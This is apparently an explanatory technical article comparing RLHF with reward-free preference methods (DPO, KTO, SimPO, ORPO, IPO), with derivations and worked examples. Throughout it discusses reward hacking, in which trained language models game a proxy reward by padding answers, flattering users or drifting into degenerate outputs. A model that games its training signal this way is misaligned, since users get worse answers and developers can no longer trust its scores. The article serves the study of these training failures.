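# Do reward-free preference optimization methods inherit reinforcement learning's alignment risks?

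## Learning from preferences with and without a reward model

Preference optimization is a stage of training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text, good or bad. Preference optimization then trains it to give the answers people want, using judgments about which of two answers is better. The older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses those judgments to build a separate reward model, which scores answers, and trains the language model to earn high scores. Newer techniques, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), omit the reward model and train the language model directly on the judgments.

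RLHF uses a scoring model as a stand-in for human judgment. Training hard against that stand-in tends to produce answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. Direct methods might avoid this problem because they have no separate scoring model, but whether they do is harder to settle than it seems.

### RLHF in three steps

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. The result is a policy, a probability distribution over possible answers y to a prompt x. The policy produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, the reference model, and measure how far the policy moves from it during later training.

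Next comes the reward model. The SFT model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and human labelers pick the one they like better. A prompt together with its preferred and dispreferred answers makes up a preference pair. Picking is easier than writing a model answer from scratch, which is a large part of why developers collect comparisons at all. They then fit a reward model, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer. To connect numbers with choices they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the chance that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ as

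P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction, so the pairs don't determine absolute scores. The pairs also provide no direct evidence about answers that appear in none of them, so the reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations.

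In the last step the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The classic choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The quantity to maximize is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over answers sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and about 0.37 if the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy splits it 90 to 10. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

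Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. This step uses reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, and the score cannot be differentiated through the choice of a token.

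### Reward hacking and its two explanations

Suppose labelers comparing summaries tended to choose the longer one, because in the pairs they saw it usually contained more of the facts. A reward model fitted to those choices may reward length itself. It might score a concise, accurate summary at 2 and a padded version with no extra facts at 3, although any labeler who saw both would prefer the concise one. PPO would then make padded summaries more likely, raising the measured reward while making the summaries worse. The KL penalty only weakly counteracts this. With β at 0.1, a padded summary that has become 100 times more likely than it was under the reference model loses only about 0.46 points, so it still scores higher than the concise one.

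*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats this sort of verbosity as a standard case of reward hacking. It also lists authoritative tone and formatting among the features that labelers reward and training then amplifies. The survey distinguishes the true objective, which developers care about but cannot observe, from a proxy reward that they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when optimization moves probability toward outputs that maximize the proxy at the expense of the true objective. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In language models the damage rarely looks like collapse, because the answers still look fine to the evaluator.

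The measurable form of the problem is called overoptimization. As training pushes the policy further from the reference model, true quality first rises and then falls. Wang and colleagues cite a strict formal definition that requires expected true reward to decrease, while other writers also count runs in which the proxy keeps rising and true quality levels off.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two prevailing explanations for overoptimization. One is that during PPO the reward model scores new answers from a policy that keeps changing, and these become less and less like the answers in the preference pairs. Some poor out-of-distribution answers get high scores by accident, and PPO then steers the policy toward them. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but experiments have shown that it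 is not enough on its own.

The other explanation is that the reward model learned a spurious correlation from the start, such as the link between length and quality in the example, and so will misjudge even ordinary answers.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a method without a reward model. If the trouble comes from scoring strange new answers, a method that generates no answers during training might avoid it. But if accidental patterns in the pairs cause the trouble, the direct method has no obvious protection, because it trains on the same pairs.

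### What direct methods take out

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, expected reward minus the KL penalty. It uses a mathematical relation between a reward function and its best policy to rewrite the reward model's training loss as a loss on the policy itself. Training then amounts to classification on a fixed set of preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, with both measured against the reference model. DPO therefore doesn't need a separate reward model, a reinforcement learning algorithm, or answers sampled from the policy during training.

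DPO's appeal was mostly practical. RLHF requires several language models and a lot of sampling, and has a reputation for instability. By contrast, *Lecture 6* from the RLHF Book, an online textbook, implements the DPO loss in four lines of code. The early results were also good. On a summarization task judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models in those experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results didn't show how the methods would compare at larger sizes. Developers soon scaled DPO up anyway. *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, gives a first-hand report of scaling it to a 70-billion-parameter model and says this intensified the debate over direct methods and reinforcement learning.

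Some early readers expected DPO to offer more than convenience. *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*, a forum summary of the paper, called it a step towards better control over models because it "removes the possibility that the reward model underfits". DPO does remove this source of error, because it has no reward model that could be too small to capture what labelers like. But a large and flexible reward model can fit every preference pair and still extrapolate badly, and fitting the policy directly does not obviously prevent this.

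Dropping the sampling step also has a drawback. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, point out that PPO can train on prompts that have no collected comparisons, since the policy writes the answers and the reward model scores them. Sampling exposes the reward model to unfamiliar answers, but PPO also applies the KL penalty to those answers, which can help keep the policy in check. DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset.

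The same paper is the source of the label "reward-free", which has caused some confusion. Xu and colleagues sort preference methods into "reward-based" ones, such as PPO, and "reward-free" ones, such as DPO, because the second group makes no explicit use of a reward function. The label is accurate as a description of the methods' components, since "reward-free" methods have no separate network that scores responses.

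The label "reward-free" is doubtful as a description of the mathematics. The DPO paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and Rafailov and colleagues mean this literally. An answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the trained policy's probability for that answer divided by the reference model's. DPO fits this reward to the preference pairs through the same Bradley–Terry formula that RLHF uses. A later talk hosted by the safety research organization FAR.AI, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, also reads the two terms in the DPO loss as implicit rewards.

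How one interprets "reward-free" affects whether it makes sense to ask if these methods are prone to reward hacking. Reward hacking requires a proxy that can diverge from the real goal. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on overoptimization, concede that the idea is "not well-defined" for direct methods, because these never learn an explicit reward to compare with true quality. They look instead for the symptom, a decline in quality as the policy drifts. If the implicit reward counts as a proxy, though, the definition applies with little difficulty. Wang and colleagues see no problem with applying it, and name DPO alongside reinforcement learning as a source of the search pressure that pushes policies into a proxy's blind spots.

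### An early conjecture

The suspicion that DPO had moved the problem arose soon after DPO was introduced, in a comment thread under an essay on the broader danger of using one fallible AI system to train another. FAR.AI had published that essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), in March 2023, two months before the DPO paper. It argues that exploiting the reward model is part of the training objective in RLHF, which would explain why reward hacking is so common. Imitation learning, which includes SFT, only trains the model to match a set of examples. Its closest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting, which the essay considers relatively benign. The essay's subjective risk estimates are high for RLHF and low to medium for imitation learning.

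DPO fits neither row well. It trains on a fixed dataset with a supervised loss, like imitation learning, but its objective comes from RLHF. After the paper appeared, one participant in the thread argued that DPO should "totally resolve the robustness concern" because it skips optimization against a reward model. Another commenter replied that if the derivation starts from the RLHF objective, the resulting policy should have similar incentives, and that reward hacking has probably "shifted from an explicit to implicit problem rather than being eliminated". This commenter held the hunch without much confidence and proposed a test modelled on an earlier RLHF study by Gao and colleagues, which measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. The 2024 experiments on direct methods later ran much the same test.

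The hunch is only suggestive. Because PPO and DPO share an objective, they would agree at a perfect optimum. But real training uses a limited number of preference pairs and stops well short of that optimum, and only PPO draws fresh samples from the model as it trains. Similar symptoms could therefore have different causes, a possibility that Rafailov and colleagues raise in the 2024 paper.

Participants in the thread also used "reward hacking" in two different senses, a confusion that persists. They listed several ways RLHF can fail. Labelers may reward the wrong thing, for instance because an answer fools them, the reward model may mispredict what labelers would say, or training may produce a capable policy that pursues some other goal. One participant used "reward hacking" only for fooled labelers and the other only for the reward model's mispredictions, and it took them some time to notice.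 Both count under the broad definition, which is scoring well on a proxy for what people want while failing at what they want. The distinction still matters because removing the reward model can help only with the reward model's mistakes. If labelers preferred flattery, DPO trains on that preference just as RLHF does.

Direct methods could inherit reinforcement learning's alignment risks in three ways, and more than one could apply in the same training run.

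Overoptimization may persist without a reward model. A bias toward length in the preference pairs would still pass into the policy, and true quality would rise and then fall as the policy moved further from the reference model, much as it does under PPO. In that case, most of what researchers know about overoptimization in RLHF should still apply, including the warning that a KL penalty is not enough to prevent it.

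The problem may instead persist in the policy itself. DPO's implicit reward also has to extrapolate beyond the preference pairs, and because it is a function of the policy's own probabilities, an extrapolation error is already an error in how likely the model is to write something. Xu and colleagues argue roughly that in RLHF a wrong score on an unfamiliar answer does harm only once reinforcement learning exploits it, whereas DPO can shift probability onto unfamiliar answers directly. DPO would also need different remedies. An RLHF developer can test the reward model on its own, or refit it to new judgments before training the policy further, but DPO has no separate reward model to test or refit.

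Direct training may add a failure that RLHF does not have. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers, so it can keep falling while both answers become less likely, as long as the dispreferred one's log-probability falls faster. Several groups have observed this. That probability moves to other answers, and the DPO loss does not directly limit which ones.

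## How DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO score answers without a reward model

DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO all score an answer using the probability the policy assigns to it, but each converts that probability into a score differently. Only DPO's score comes with a proof that links it to the reward in RLHF. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and its steps show which parts of DPO it depends on.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

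Write π(y|x) for the policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's. If the policy can take any probabilities at all, the best policy under the RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The products no longer add up to one, so the formula divides them by their sum, the normalizer Z(x). No other policy does better because the RLHF objective for any policy π equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence subtracted from it is positive unless π equals π*.

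Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives A a weight of 0.5 × e, or about 1.359, and leaves B and C at 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing these weights by their sum, Z ≈ 1.859, gives a policy of about 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108. B and C keep their ratio of three to two because their rewards are equal.

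Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. For A it is ln(0.731/0.5), or 0.380, and for B and C it is −0.620. Each is the true reward minus ln Z (0.620), so the rewards' absolute level is lost, but A's reward is still exactly one point higher than B's and C's.

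Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Since β ln Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β ln[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β ln[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns a lead in points into a chance of winning. The formula now needs only two models' probabilities for two answers. The last step puts the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* and looks for the parameters θ that make the labelers' choices most probable. With y_w for the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l for the dispreferred one (the loser), the loss on a pair is

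DPO loss = −ln σ(β ln[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Under the policy in the example, a pair in which A was preferred to B would have a loss of 0.31.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward this way doesn't rule anything out. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each family of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one member with the form of an implicit reward, the one whose normalizer equals 1. In the example, that member is 0.380, −0.620, −0.620. Implicit rewards can therefore only be used to compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 0.4 on one prompt and 0.2 on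 another doesn't show that the first answer is better, because the implicit reward subtracts a separate β ln Z for each prompt.

### What a training step does

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against its gradient. For one pair, with r̂ as the implicit reward, the gradient is

−β × σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ ln π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ ln π_θ(y_l|x)]

The term in brackets sets the direction of each step, raising the preferred answer's log-probability and lowering the dispreferred one's. The σ factor weights the step by how wrongly the implicit reward currently orders the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.12 once the preferred answer leads by two points, and rises to 0.88 if that answer trails by two. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left the weight out.

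β also determines how far probabilities have to move. With β at 1, a one-point lead requires the preferred answer to become 2.7 times more likely relative to the dispreferred one than it was under the reference model. With β at 0.1 the same lead requires a factor of about 22,000. So a small β allows more drift, as it does in RLHF.

DPO's mechanism differs from PPO's, though, because the DPO loss has no KL term. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey that tries to unify the theory of preference methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution. PPO, by contrast, applies its KL penalty throughout training.

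The survey also warns that implicit rewards are poorly calibrated where the reference model's probability is very small. An answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets an implicit reward of 6.9β, while one that rises from 1% to 90% gets only 4.5β. The policy still almost never generates the first answer, despite its higher reward.

The choice of reference model therefore matters. Ideally, it is the SFT model that generated the answers in the dataset. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

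### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

The derivation assumed that the policy can assign any probabilities to answers. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) states that RLHF and DPO give equally good results under exact optimization if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimal policy.

Real language models can't set the probability of each answer independently. They have billions of parameters, but there are far more possible answers, so changing the probability of one changes others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO therefore finds the implicit reward that best fits the preference data among those the policy can express, and that which reward fits best depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

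Their counterexample has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. Almost all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The first is better by one point, and with β at 1, DPO fits this by setting θ close to 1. The probabilities become roughly 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the best answer is now the least likely, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even with error-free labels and unlimited data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ the other way, because its updates depend on the rewards of all three answers.

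A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, and we can't tell from the example how often this happens in practice. But Gopalan and colleagues report that a corrected version of DPO, with extra variables to account for the misfit, consistently matched held-out human preferences better than the original. That suggests the problem isn't limited to such simple cases.

A second objection, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, is less convincing as it stands. They argue that DPO rewards relative gain over the reference model, and so can end up favouring the dispreferred answer. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the dispreferred one 50%, and the true rewards differ by one point. With β at 1, the RLHF-optimal policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other by a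 factor of 2.7, but the dispreferred answer is still about 18 times more likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability in every pair.

The "only if" is too strong. In this example RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, since both start from the formula for π*. The derivation requires the preferred answer's probability to rise relative to the other answer's, but not to exceed it. The example does show a weakness that both methods share when the reference model is bad and β is large. At a β of 0.1, the preferred answer would easily become the more probable one.

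*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for labelers who disagree. If 60% of labelers prefer one answer but the reference model is twice as likely to give the other, the optimal DPO policy with β = 1 still favours the minority's choice by 4 to 3.

Yang and colleagues make a stronger case about training itself. The weight in DPO's gradient depends only on how much the preferred answer has gained on the dispreferred one, so it shrinks even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Stopping training early could therefore leave many pairs wrongly ranked. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured something close to this in *SimPO*, finding that the model gave the dispreferred answer a higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly.

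### KTO: one answer and one label

KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, trains on individual answers instead of pairs. Each example is a prompt, an answer and a label of good or bad, such as a thumbs-up from a user. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

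KTO's score is s = ln[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is DPO's implicit reward without the β. With no second answer to compare against, the loss compares s with a baseline z₀:

loss on a good answer = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(s − z₀))]

loss on a bad answer = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))]

KTO's weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, respectively. If undesirable answers outnumber desirable ones ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a λ_D of 10 to 15 with λ_U at 1.

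The baseline z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. For the three-answer policy above, it is 0.111. If A is labelled good, its loss is 0.43, and if B is labelled bad, its loss is 0.32. A policy that raises a good answer's score by changing its behaviour broadly also raises z₀, so it gains little. Leaving z₀ out lowered scores by 3.6 and 4.0 points on two reasoning benchmarks.

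Computing z₀ properly would mean sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. Training also doesn't send gradients through z₀, so it is not a KL penalty of the kind PPO uses, even though it stands for a KL divergence.

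DPO gives close to the maximum weight to a pair that the implicit reward orders very wrongly. In KTO, the update shrinks as the score moves far from the baseline in either direction, so a good label on an answer with a very low score has almost no effect. This helps when the label is a mistake, but it also means the model may never learn from hard examples that are labeled correctly.

KTO's score may not be a reward in the way DPO's is. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that at the RLHF optimum, β times the score equals the true reward minus the usual β ln Z. But that result describes the policy RLHF would produce, and KTO's loss may lead to a different one. Suppose 60% of users label an answer good and 40% label it bad. With both weights at 1 and z₀ held fixed, the average loss is 0.6 − 0.2 × σ(β(s − z₀)), which keeps falling as the score rises. At KTO's optimum, the score therefore reflects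 which label has the majority but not how large the majority is. In DPO, by contrast, a 60–40 split between two answers has a best gap of ln 1.5, about 0.41 points.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, goes back to pairs and drops the reference model. Its score is the average log-probability per token, times β:

score = (β/|y|) × ln π_θ(y|x)

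where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The loss is

SimPO loss = −ln σ(score of y_w − score of y_l − γ)

Meng and colleagues chose this score because it is close to what guides the model when it writes, when it favours likely text and uses no reference model. The mismatch they found in DPO can't arise here, because whenever the score orders a pair correctly, the preferred answer also has the higher average log-probability.

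Dividing by length is essential. A long answer's total log-probability is lower because it adds up more negative terms. If the preferred answer is the longer one, training on totals has to raise the probability of long text to put that answer ahead. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model produced long, repetitive answers. The length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers.

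The margin γ requires the preferred answer's score to exceed the dispreferred answer's by a set amount. Suppose the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.6 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the dispreferred one, and β is 2. The preferred answer's score is then higher by 0.36. The loss would be 0.53 with no margin, but it is 0.76 with γ at 0.5 because the difference in scores is smaller than the margin.

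SimPO has no KL penalty, explicit or implied. The β in its score scales differences between answers and does not control distance from a reference model. In the experiments, the policy still stayed fairly close to its starting point, which Meng and colleagues attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They acknowledge that without such a penalty, SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, where the loss is low but the model is degenerate.

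### ORPO: imitation plus an odds ratio

ORPO also has no reference model, and it combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used SFT to train a small model on only the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, and found that the dispreferred answers became more likely too. Both kinds of answer share the dataset's style, and SFT has no term that makes the dispreferred ones less likely, so ORPO adds one.

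It starts from the same per-token average as SimPO. Let P(y|x) be the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and define

odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

The full loss is

ORPO loss = SFT loss on y_w − λ × ln σ(ln[odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x)])

With the same probabilities as before, 0.6 and 0.5, the odds are 1.5 and 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Since σ(ln 1.5) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, the preference term is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The SFT loss per token is also 0.51, but only because the dispreferred answer has odds of exactly 1. With λ at 0.1, a value that Hong and colleagues used for their Mistral model, the total is 0.56, and most of it comes from the SFT loss.

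The preference term's gradient has a weight of 1/(1 + odds ratio), which is 0.4 in this example and shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the dispreferred one. DPO has a similar weight, but it depends on the policy's gain over a reference model instead of the policy's current odds. Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because a ratio of probabilities has to become more extreme to reduce the loss by the same amount. They argue that using probabilities would suppress dispreferred answers too harshly in a model that is still learning the basic task.

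"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" describes odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to write the answer than not to write it. That isn't true when the odds are computed from a length-normalized probability. A 100-token answer with a geometric mean probability of 0.6 per token has a total probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so the model will practically never write that exact text. ORPO's odds are better treated as a convenient score than read literally.

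Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, noticed that ORPO's preference term already contains its imitation term. Expanding the preference term gives −ln P(y_w|x), which rewards the preferred answer directly, plus terms that involve the dispreferred one. They therefore moved SFT into a separate stage and gave ORPO a β that scales the log-odds. This makes ORPO's formula look more like DPO's, but the new β still doesn't tie the policy to a reference model.

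### Which of these scores is a reward?

| Method | Training labels | Score for an answer | Reference model in the loss | Relation to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | β ln(π/π_ref) | Yes | Same optimum, if the policy is flexible enough |
| KTO | Single good or bad labels | ln(π/π_ref), compared with z₀ | Yes | Same form of score, different loss |
| SimPO | Pairs | (β/length) × ln π | No | Partial, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty |
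| ORPO | Pairs | ln(P/(1 − P)) | No | No comparable derivation |

Of these four methods, only DPO learns a reward in the strict sense, because only its loss fits β ln(π/π_ref) to preference pairs the way RLHF fits a reward model. Every policy contains a reward in a trivial sense, because any policy, even one trained with ORPO or plain SFT, is the RLHF optimum for the reward β ln(π/π_ref), whatever reference model and β are chosen.

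SimPO is closer to RLHF than it first appears. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α sets the size of the bonus. The same steps as in DPO then give a score of α ln π, with no reference model. This is equivalent to using a uniform reference model, in which every string of tokens is equally likely.

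This derivation accounts for the core of SimPO, but Çağatan and Akgün say it doesn't produce the length normalization and margin used in practice. Length normalization also interferes with the derivation. The normalizer Z cancels because ln Z has the same coefficient for both answers. Length normalization makes that coefficient depend on length, so Z cancels only when the answers are equally long.

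A uniform reference also gives much weaker protection than an SFT model, because it keeps the model close to random strings rather than sensible text. Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus in actual reinforcement learning, on a summarization task with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty worked well, all three models overoptimized whatever the size of the bonus. At lower rates the smallest and largest became stable, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to improve on its SFT starting point. These were single runs on one task, and SimPO itself trains on a fixed dataset, where the same instability may not appear. Still, they show that a method can be derived from a reinforcement learning objective without gaining the benefits of a KL penalty.

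Raheja and Pochhi present DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO as special cases of one objective, ΨPO, which applies a chosen function to the gap between two implicit rewards. One function gives DPO, and another gives IPO, which aims for a fixed gap. But their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and an older margin-based method, SLiC-HF. The objective as they write it needs a reference model, which SimPO and ORPO don't have, and a pair of answers, which KTO doesn't need. Their survey is more useful as a list of design choices than as a proof that the methods share one objective.

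So theorems about DPO need checking before anyone applies them to the other methods. A guarantee that relies on the reference model doesn't limit how far SimPO or ORPO will drift, since neither uses one. Problems found in DPO may not carry over either. Yang and colleagues describe one in which a pair's loss shrinks because of gains over a poor reference model, and this can't occur in that form without a reference model. These differences between methods may not show up in benchmark results, though. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice between DPO's ratio and ORPO's odds made little difference to quality once they had tuned both.

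A score that isn't strictly a reward can also be a poor measure of quality. Meng and colleagues trained SimPO models with a range of margins (γ). As γ increased, the preferred answer got the higher score in more of the held-out pairs, but the models' win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

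## Overfitting to preference pairs and the answers no pair covers

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes ideal data, with enough labels to show how often people prefer one answer to another. A typical preference dataset has only two answers for each prompt and one label for the pair. With so few labels, DPO can overfit. Because the pairs leave out almost every possible answer, very different policies can also have the same DPO loss.

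### When one answer always wins

Suppose every labeler prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, any finite lead in A's reward over B's leaves B some chance of winning, so a wider lead always fits the labels better. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that, at the RLHF optimum, the ratio of B's probability to A's is the reference model's ratio times exp(−lead/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. As the lead grows without limit, B's probability goes to zero at any β, so the KL penalty no longer holds the policy near the reference model.

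The labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labelers will all pick the same answer about 52% of the time. In a dataset with one label per pair, every pair's labels are unanimous, however much people disagree.

To see the effect on DPO, let h be the log-ratio margin, the amount by which training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the dispreferred one's:

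h = ln[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − ln[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The DPO loss is −ln σ(βh), which keeps falling as h grows and never reaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a replacement, identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss has a definite target:

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target is a margin of 5. The two losses then compare as follows:

| Margin h | Preferred answer's relative gain | DPO loss | IPO loss |
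|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.69 | 25 |
| 5 | 148 times | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.31 | 25 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 0.007 | 2,025 |

IPO's loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 5. DPO's loss there is still 0.47, and its gradient keeps widening the margin.

RLHF maximizes a reward that can be any size, whereas IPO's target comes from maximizing the chance that the policy's answer beats one drawn from the same source as the dataset's answers, minus the usual KL penalty. That chance can't exceed 1, so the penalty can always outweigh it if β is large enough. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and in the data, and one always beats the other. Against a random draw, the winner's chance is 3/4, counting a tie with itself as half a win, and the loser's is 1/4. The target margin is the difference, 1/2, divided by β. IPO's best policy therefore gives the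 winner a probability of 0.62 if β is 1 and 0.51 if β is 10, while DPO's gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into two parts, which helps to explain the difference. For a single labelled pair, with z = βh, the split is

−ln σ(z) = −z/2 + ln(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2))

The first term pushes the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one. The second term doesn't depend on the label and is smallest at z = 0, where the pair has the same relative probabilities as under the reference model, so it acts as a regularizer. But for large z it grows by about z/2, almost as fast as the first term falls, so it slows the margin's growth without stopping it. IPO's loss also combines a linear term with a regularizer, but its regularizer is h², which eventually grows faster than the linear term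 falls.

### Why RLHF often escapes, and how far DPO gets

The same argument applies to an explicit reward model, because unanimous labels have no finite best fit there either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF avoids this problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which therefore underfits. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still works during reinforcement learning. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

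Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy with three possible answers (A, B and C) and one adjustable number for each. The data contained one comparison of each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO put essentially all the probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as β rose. They point out that the opposite case, an answer that never wins, is more common in real data. An answer that appears only once or twice may lose every time, and DPO then drives its probability toward zero on very little evidence.

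These runs were extreme, though. Training used each of the three comparisons about 54,000 times (18,000 steps with nine comparisons per step), while a language model usually sees each pair only once or a few times. The gradient also weakens as the implicit reward gap grows. With two answers and plain gradient descent, widening the gap to five points takes about 56 times as many steps as widening it to one, and widening it to ten takes about 8,100 times as many. Optimizers that rescale small gradients, such as the one in these experiments, widen the gap faster. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the argument relies on unbounded rewards. The argument correctly describes where DPO would end up, but a practical run may stop long before that.

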